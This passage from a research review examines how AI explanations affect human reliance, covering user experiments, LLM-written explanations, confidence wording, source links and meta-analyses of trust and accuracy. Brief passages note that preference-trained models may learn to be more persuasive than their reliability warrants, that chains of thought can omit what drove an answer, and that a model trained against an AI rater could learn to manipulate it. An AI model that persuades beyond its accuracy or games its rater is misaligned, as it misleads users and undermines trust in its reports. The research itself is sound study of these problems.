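People also use explanations to draw conclusions about parts of the model that the explanations don't describe. In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of a feature's score as evidence of which way to change that feature, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Four participants also inferred a feature's general effect from the direction of a single counterfactual change, and some assumed that a pattern seen for one applicant would hold for others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that experts have made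 similar mistakes in published applied papers, treating a score of φ as the amount the prediction would change if the feature increased by one unit.

### When true causal information makes decisions worse

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) found in *How causal information affects decisions* that even correct information about causes can do harm. In experiments that involved no AI system, they asked people to choose the best advice for someone in an everyday situation, and gave some of them a short text or a diagram of causes and effects based on standard guidance.

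In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The correct answer was to maintain a healthy diet. Of the people given no extra information, 88.8 per cent chose it, compared with 82.7 per cent of those who read the causal text and 80.1 per cent of those who saw the diagram. Many of the others chose a half-hour walk every weekend. Perhaps the extra information reminded them of several causes without showing how much difference one walk a week would make.

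On a less familiar question, about managing type 2 diabetes, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9 to 86.6 per cent among people without the disease. Among the 23 people with it, the share fell from 61.5 to 50.0 per cent, but the group was so small that the drop could easily be chance. The main results held up when Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants. They also found that the diagram lowered the share of people who were very confident from 83 to 70 per cent on the weight question, and raised it from 42 to 69 per cent on the diabetes question.

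Their explanation is that experienced people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. Results from a later question on retirement savings support this only in part. Causal information lowered correct answers from 70.3 to 58.0 per cent, but its effect did not differ significantly between people with and without experience of managing a retirement plan. Participants could use the diagrams, since about 80 per cent answered correctly when asked about invented robots and aliens, though those questions may have been easier. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, have begun to look for the mechanism by comparing people's decisions with their written accounts of how they made them.

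*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service used a model's predictions of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation showed a feature whose role in the model conflicted with their own beliefs. Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones, so the counsellors gave it too much causal weight. An experienced loan officer could have the same problem, even with an accurate explanation.

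### When explanations are wrong about the model

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurately explanations described what an AI system had based its decisions on. They showed 200 people graphs of measurements over time, which a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each graph supposedly marked the part the AI had used. The highlight overlapped with the part it had actually used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants used the highlights to predict the AI's decisions on 20 more.

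People predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70 or 55 per cent accurate than when they were 100 per cent accurate, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, and even with perfect highlights only some people did. A few participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

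This is good evidence that whether an explanation is true to the model can matter to users, at least when the errors are large. Raising a method's faithfulness score by a few points may not help anyone. The graphs had no meaning outside the experiment, however, so the AI's decisions could not be right or wrong, and the study measured only whether people understood the AI, not whether they knew when to follow it.

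Baer and colleagues also review three experiments in which people worked with AI support on bird species, architectural styles or logic puzzles, and deliberately incorrect explanations made them perform worse. In these tasks, people could often see that an explanation didn't fit the picture or the puzzle. When an explanation fits the case but is false about the model, the user has no such mismatch to notice.

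### Causability

Holzinger and colleagues proposed the term "causability" for the extent to which an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding. The same explanation may therefore have high causability for a pathologist and low causability for a patient. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* says causability should measure the quality of explanations, as usability measures the quality of use. The paper refers to Pearl's three levels, with questions such as whether a treatment would cure a patient and whether the treatment cured her.

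The System Causability Scale, which followed in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, is much less ambitious. It is a questionnaire in which users rate how far they agree with ten statements. One statement is that the explanations helped them understand causality, and another is that the data included all the relevant known causal factors. The rest cover things like whether the explanations arrived in time, whether users could change the level of detail, and whether they needed help. If each answer earns one to five points, an explanation could get the lowest mark on both causal statements and still score 42 out of 50. In the paper's illustration, one doctor applies the scale to a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease.

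A quick questionnaire like this can show a hospital that an interface is confusing, but it measures whether users feel they understand the causes, not whether they do. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious gap. In their experiment, self-reported ratings correlated with how well people predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. The ratings were therefore uninformative when explanations contained errors, which is when a warning is most needed. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey, adds that measuring how causal an explanation is may not help with medical decisions, which require knowing how things respond to an intervention.

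### Crossing true explanations with right advice

Together, these experiments varied the wording of explanations, their truth about the model and their truth about the world, each to some degree. Warren and colleagues varied wording, as did Celar and Byrne in their first two experiments. Tešić and Hahn stipulated that their counterfactuals were true of an imaginary model, but the counterfactuals' truth about the world differed by factor. Zheng and colleagues compared giving people true information about the world with giving them none, and Baer and colleagues varied truth about the model. None of the experiments asked people to accept or reject a system's advice while varying the truth of the explanation separately from the correctness of the advice.

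Celar and Byrne came closest, in two further experiments with 370 people. They reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less could supposedly put a driver over the limit. People's own decisions matched the app's wrong ones only 43 per cent of the time with the alcohol app, compared with 53 per cent with the chemicals app. People who knew something about alcohol evidently resisted the errors. But the decision and the explanation were always wrong together, so either could have alerted them. Celar and Byrne call for tests that pair incorrect decisions with correct explanations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates decisions from reasons differently, by letting people choose among AI advisers that agree with them on one or the other, but it deals with questions of values, which may have no correct answer.

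A crossed experiment could use an invented chemical-safety task. Participants would first learn that a chemical's danger depends on its concentration and temperature, and not on the colour of its label. The researchers would build the model, so they would know which feature it used in each case. Suppose that in 70 of 100 cases the model relies on concentration and is right in 63 of them; the other 7 are wrong because it ignores temperature. In the remaining 30 cases it relies on label colour, which happened to correlate with danger in its training data, and is right in only 12. Overall, its advice is right in 75 cases.

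One group would read true explanations, such as "If the label had been green, the system would have called this chemical safe." Another would read the same kinds of explanation, shuffled among the cases so that they had no connection with what the model did. Now take a participant who accepts advice that cites concentration and rejects advice that cites colour:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
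|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 63 of 75 (84%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 81 of 100 |
| Shuffled explanations (on average) | 70% | 70% | 60 of 100 |

Both groups would see equally plausible explanations equally often, so any difference between them would have to come from whether the explanations were true of the model. A third group would see only the advice, and a participant who accepted all of it would be right 75 times. A fourth group would always read that the model had relied on concentration. This group might well report the highest trust and causability, although its explanations would not help participants tell right advice from wrong.

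Even with true explanations, this participant would still follow seven pieces of wrong advice, because advice based on a real cause can be wrong. The experiment should also include a version in which the model is right equally often whichever feature it uses. If people still reject the advice that cites label colour, they are judging whether a reason sounds sensible rather than whether it predicts errors.

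Within each group, half the participants could read explanations worded with "because" and half with "if". At the end, the researchers could ask everyone how to make a dangerous chemical safe. Anyone who suggests changing the label has wrongly concluded that, because the label affects the model's prediction, it also affects the chemical's safety.

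## User experiments with explanations written by language models

In the chemical-safety experiment, the researchers would write every explanation and know which ones were true. When people use a chatbot, the same system writes both the answer they are judging and the explanation, which is fluent and supports the answer.

Explanations written by language models need not be faithful, but users often assume that they are. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, rejected the idea.

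Language models write supporting explanations for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, and their chains of thought can leave out what changed the answer, as the hint tests showed. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 experiment with flawed chains of thought, found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and less on whether its reasoning was sound.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

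A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability helps predict whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get that information from reading the model's explanation. The 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

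The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability people give that an answer is right and the share of answers that are right. If people give 90 per cent to a group of answers and 60 per cent of them are right, the gap is 0.3. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

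| | Model's own probability | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

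People who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, most of their mistakes came from believing the models too much.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third kind gave no reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors, since discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

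The same experiment varied the stated confidence by beginning explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual probability. People adjusted their estimates to the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to a probability of 0.65, and "sure" above 0.75. The better results under "matched wording" come from these judgements.

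The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, and calibration error was 0.20 instead of 0.15. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, and someone who did might learn to take the wording more seriously.

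After judging each exam answer, participants chose their own. Matched wording had improved their estimates, but it didn't make these choices more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who can look it up or put off the decision.

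### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half of the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, three links to sources, both, or neither. The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and led to real and mostly accurate pages.

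| Answer came with | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The useful comparison is therefore between conditions. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant.

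Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65 per cent said they would be likely to ask one, compared with 28 per cent when it came with an explanation.

The benefit of links is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer more than half the time. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

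Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million of 430 million people, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent.

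The researchers had not planted these contradictions, and there were only three such questions, so something else about them might explain the result. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contained one.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

People often use a language model for problems whose answers they cannot check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) simulated this situation with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about physics or chemistry but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents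 for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups read explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups read arguments for the answer, and the other read arguments for and against it.

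| Participants saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with two-sided arguments. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right answers by more. These results do not support the paper's conclusions that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or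 not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

These results are uncertain because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Differences of seven points, like those between two-sided arguments and the answer alone, could easily be due to chance. The two-sided argument had the lowest rate of accepted errors, so it is worth testing on more people, but this experiment can't establish that it works.

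Participants said that 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the chains of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But DeepSeek V3, which wrote the one-sided arguments, had no part in producing the answers, so its arguments could not report how R1 reached them. Readers mistook the plausibility of these arguments for insight into R1.

People accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the chain of thought helpful, compared with 36 per cent when they didn't. But their judgements were accurate 56 per cent of the time when they found it helpful and 67 per cent when they didn't. So users' feeling that they understand the AI is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

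### Explanations that cite clues

Expert users might be harder to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then decided what to submit. The 16 systems in the tournament used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were between 30 and 80 per cent accurate. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, and their final answers were right 82 per cent of the time.

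Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. They do not say whether this is an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. If teams otherwise abandoned 60 per cent of their wrong answers, the new rate could be 72 per cent or about 67. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their finding that teams with a wrong answer missed an available right one only 3.9 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

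The 12 per cent covers only cases where the team's first answer was wrong, so it doesn't show whether cited clues also led teams to abandon right answers. The explanations also weren't randomly assigned, and a question with an obvious clue may be easier for an AI to answer and explain, and for a team to reconsider. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes.

Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these features were weak predictors of whether the answer was correct. Ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, and of how coherent its reasoning was, predicted correctness much better. However, GPT-4o gave those ratings, and they may have reflected knowledge of some of the answers. Citing evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both the teams'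 choices and correctness.

When a team and an AI disagreed, the stated confidence scores were almost no help in finding out who was right. The scores came from different systems and were not comparable, so a score of 90 per cent from one could indicate a less reliable answer than 80 per cent from another.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy should lower belief in wrong answers without lowering belief in right ones. These are the changes measured so far for links and two-sided arguments, in percentage points.

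| Change in what people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Links added to a bare answer | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Links added to an explanation | +1.7 | −5.9 |
| Arguments for and against added to a bare answer | +7.3 | −7.3 |
| Arguments for and against instead of an argument for | −6.3 | −11.1 |

The evidence is strongest for adding links to answers. Links helped in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, whether or not the answer also had an explanation. Two-sided arguments look equally good when compared with an answer without an explanation, but chatbots rarely give such answers. Compared with one-sided arguments, which users are more likely to see, two-sided arguments lowered belief in wrong answers, but they also lowered belief in right answers by a smaller amount.

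Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence widens the gap between how much people believe right answers and how much they believe wrong ones. But people also believe right answers less when the model is unsure of them, and its confident mistakes remain just as persuasive.

Other ways of stating uncertainty have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced overreliance but did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. This suggests that people became more cautious but no better at judging when to rely on the AI. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. A single indication for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty in the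 relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt that the AI had already done the checking. Combining such marks with links could therefore reduce the benefit of the links.

Visible contradictions reduced belief in wrong answers more than anything else in the table, but their effect on belief in right answers is unknown. The trivia tournament suggests that disagreement, though a fair reason for doubt, may make people doubt right answers too. When both AI systems gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45 per cent of the time, even if one of the two was right.

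### Stronger models

Developers have since released much stronger models than any in these experiments. The researchers also kept accuracy artificially low, at or near 50 per cent in most cases, to get enough wrong answers to study.

A remedy that works well when the model is 50 per cent accurate may be a bad choice when it is 90 per cent accurate. The table shows how many of people's final answers would be right if they kept agreeing with the model's right and wrong answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured.

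| Answer came with | AI right half the time (%) | AI right 90% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Links | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and links | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Links alone give the best result with the weaker AI, but adding the explanation is better with the stronger one, as it was for the loan officers whose model was right twice as often as it was wrong. Someone who accepted everything from the stronger AI would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four groups. Real users would presumably notice its accuracy and trust it more, so the measured rates probably wouldn't hold. The added trust would make users more accurate, but they would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

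Those errors may also be harder to spot. An explanation from a stronger model is less likely to contradict itself within a paragraph, and Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to have little effect when noticing them takes expertise. Two-sided arguments could fail in a similar way if a model argues well for a wrong answer and finds only weak objections to it. Links depend less on the model's abilities, since a page that contradicts the answer does so however well the model writes. But links only help with questions that an existing page can settle, and people ask stronger models questions that no page can settle.

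Stated confidence may carry over better to stronger models, provided that it still distinguishes their doubtful answers from their reliable ones. On a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, the small GPT-4o model was right 85 per cent of the time, and its confidence had a discrimination of 0.85. People's discrimination was about 0.6 with the default explanations from all three models, so there was no sign that they found this model's explanations more informative than those of the older models. The questions differed, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no reason to expect that better models will solve the problem just by writing better explanations.

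### Rewarding explanations that inform

All of these experiments changed how people see an answer without training a model to explain differently. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training is part of the problem. Developers train language models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so models may learn to be more convincing than they should be. Alternatively, a model that has already written an answer may simply continue with text that fits it. Nobody has yet tested which of these is responsible.

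Kim and colleagues recommend optimizing explanations for appropriate reliance as well as for satisfaction. One way would be to show raters an answer with its explanation, ask for the probability that the answer is right, and penalize the model by the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If the answer is wrong, a persuasive explanation that leads a rater to say 90 per cent gets a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, while one that points out a weak step and leads her to say 30 per cent gets 0.09. If the answer is right, the same estimates get penalties of 0.01 and 0.49. To keep its penalties low, a model would have to persuade raters when its answer is right and raise doubts when it is wrong.

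The training questions would need known answers, and the model would have to get enough of them wrong. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, persuading raters that all its answers are right results in an average penalty of only 0.09, so learning to express doubt would improve its score very little. Human raters are also expensive. Developers might replace them with another language model, but the model in training could then learn to influence the replacement in ways that don't help people.

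Such training could reveal only the doubts that a model's own computations support, so readers would still need outside evidence to catch confident errors. Because so few people click links, designers could place them above the explanation, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or show the relevant sentence from the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tests another option for fact-checking, which is to explain how the evidence makes the model uncertain instead of arguing for its verdict.

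A fair test would compare these designs with a model's ordinary explanations. It would use a model that is right about 90 per cent of the time and ask enough questions to produce many errors. The experimenters should plant contradictions in the explanations for some right answers and add links to some wrong answers, pointing to pages that seem to support them.

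## Meta-analyses of trust and performance

Most experiments on explanations are too small to measure an effect of a few percentage points reliably, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers have used meta-analyses to estimate how explanations affect the accuracy of people's decisions and how explainability relates to trust.

### How to read a pooled estimate

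*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether meals contained more than a certain share of fat. People who saw only an AI's advice got 68 per cent right, and people who also saw explanations got 74 per cent. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the standardized difference is 6 / 12 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes results from different tasks comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

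A pooled difference is an average over many comparisons, weighted towards the more precise results. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. Heterogeneity is how much the true effect differs between comparisons. Researchers often measure it with I², the percentage of the variation in results that is not due to chance.

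### The effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study measured how often people made the right choice and gave each person only one kind of support. Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output, so the results concern decisions rather than understanding of the model.

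| Comparison | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
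| – examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The difference of 0.52, from 4,589 participants, includes the benefit of the AI's advice itself. The comparison with AI-only support, from 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of explanations, which is very small.

In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues list, the standard deviation of people's scores was mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. If it is 10, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 percentage points. A loan officer who makes 75 correct decisions out of 100 with the model's advice alone would make about 76 with explanations added. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with explanations would have the higher score about 52.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The effect, if real, could still matter to a bank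 that makes 100,000 decisions a year, because about 900 more of them would be correct.

Haag concludes that the true benefit of explanations is probably smaller than the pooled estimate of 0.09. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomized trials. Common problems were failing to explain how participants were assigned to groups, removing participants afterwards, and not fixing an analysis plan in advance. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger benefits, and the differences between the three risk groups were statistically significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled difference falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

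The ratings were also fairly lenient. A study whose only fault was the lack of a preregistered plan still counted as low risk, because few researchers in this field preregister. Haag also calls the result for the middle group significant, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The low-risk studies don't show that explanations are useless, because their interval extends to 0.14. A standard test found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results.

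For the comparison with AI-only support, I² was 50 per cent. Haag describes the results as highly diverse and suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task. But removing five outliers from the 68 comparisons lowered I² to 15 per cent and left the pooled difference at 0.10. Although removing outliers always makes results look more alike, a drop this large suggests that most of the experiments are consistent with a small effect.

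The differences between types of explanation were not significant. Haag infers that the type does not systematically affect performance, but the data can't establish that. The interval for counterfactual explanations ranges from a modest harm to a modest benefit. That group also includes anchors, which name the features that are enough to keep a prediction the same, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of counterfactuals. These findings don't address recourse, because the participants were choosing answers rather than looking for a way to change a decision about themselves.

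Schemmer and colleagues, some of whom later ran the hotel review experiment, published the earlier meta-analysis. It covered only nine articles, with eleven comparisons between explained advice and AI-only support. The pooled difference was 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which was not significant. Haag's estimate is almost the same but more precise. However, Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag treated advice with a confidence score as AI-only support.

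Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, that range would run from about six points less accuracy to about seven points more. A hospital or bank can therefore infer little from an average near zero about how its own explanations would affect accuracy.

### Explanations in human-AI teams

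*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on both.

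Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these may differ in many other ways. The results were also highly heterogeneous, with an I² of 97.7 per cent for the comparison with the better partner. The researchers suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Still, their result is in the same direction as Haag's.

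The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People working alone were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI's help raised this to 69 per cent, still below the AI alone. At classifying birds, they were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI.

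Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust an AI's advice. If they are right, people recognize wrong advice largely because they know the subject, and an explanation can only partly replace that knowledge. However, part of the pattern has a simpler cause, which is that people lose more by departing from the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate.

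### The association with trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability would then account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it moderate. The paper also gives a second estimate, 0.194, with a test statistic that would imply an interval more than twice as wide. Results varied a lot between studies (I² was 78 per cent). Given the reported variance, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37.

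It is unclear what this correlation measures. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as the cause and trust as the effect, but they don't say how each study measured explainability. If researchers decide at random who gets an explanation, a difference in trust is an effect of the explanation. But if people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, anyone who likes the system for some other reason may rate it highly on both. At least some of the studies probably used such ratings, since the inclusion criteria mention composite reliability, a statistic for questionnaire scales.

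Sixty studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but they do not explain how they obtained correlations from the ones they kept. The accepted manuscript doesn't list the 90 studies, so readers cannot check. The definition of trust is also very broad, covering both trust that people form from all the relevant information and trust that somebody instils by presenting selected information.

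Even a reliable positive correlation between explanations and trust would not clearly be a good result. Explanations that calibrated trust perfectly would raise it in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so the average correlation could be close to zero in a sample with equal numbers of each.

### Why trust could rise without much gain in accuracy

The correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a standardized difference of about 0.4 if it came from comparing two equally sized groups, one with explanations and one without. That is more than four times Haag's 0.09. We would expect this gap if explanations made people trust right and wrong advice alike, because accepting more wrong advice would cancel most of the benefit of accepting more right advice.

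However, an accuracy figure alone can't show whether this happened. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 75 of them. The table shows four ways explanations could change how often people follow the advice. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| What explanations do | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all advice more persuasive | +2 | +2 | +1 |
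| Make wrong advice especially persuasive | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Help people judge the advice | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Make people sceptical, mainly of wrong advice | −1 | −7 | +1 |

Accuracy rises by one point in every case, which is roughly what Haag found. But when explanations make wrong advice especially persuasive, people get worse at telling right advice from wrong, and their accuracy rises only because the AI is usually right.

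None of the four meta-analyses pools overreliance, so evidence on which case is typical has to come from individual experiments. Schemmer and colleagues cite three of their nine articles as evidence that explanations make people accept more advice, and only one as showing some form of appropriate reliance. In that one, the experiment on the fat content of meals, example-based explanations helped people spot the AI's errors better than rule-based explanations did, but people preferred the rule-based ones and trusted them more.

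*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), another of the nine articles, found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly change this.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how accuracy can rise without better judgement. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, made up of 20.8 per cent in which the AI was right and 9.7 per cent in which it was wrong. Overriding the AI therefore introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one, so anything that made people do it less would have raised their scores. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 per cent with the simplest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, but only because people followed the advice more often.

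These experiments make indiscriminate trust a plausible reason why explanations have a visible association with trust but produce only a tiny average gain in accuracy. They don't prove it, because several other things would produce the same pattern. The analyses of trust and accuracy drew on different studies, with different tasks and participants. The correlation with trust may come largely from people who simply liked a system. Explanations could also raise reported trust while barely changing behaviour, or help in some experiments and do harm in others.

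### Reporting right and wrong advice separately

Vaccaro and colleagues call for shared benchmark tasks, standard measures, and a public repository for raw data and records of how people used each system. Their analysis required the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and both together. Those three figures show whether combining people with an AI is worthwhile, but they aren't enough to distinguish the four cases in the table.

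To do that, a meta-analysis needs two rates for each group: R, the share of right advice that people follow, and W, the share of wrong advice that they follow. With 1 for the group with explanations and 0 for AI-only support, the change in how well people distinguish the two is

Δ = (R₁ − W₁) − (R₀ − W₀).

The cases in the table have Δ values of 0, −2, +2 and +6 points, from top to bottom. Δ is zero for the loan officers whose correct decisions rose from 19 to 21 out of 30. The change in W should also appear separately, because Δ can be positive even when people follow more wrong advice than before.

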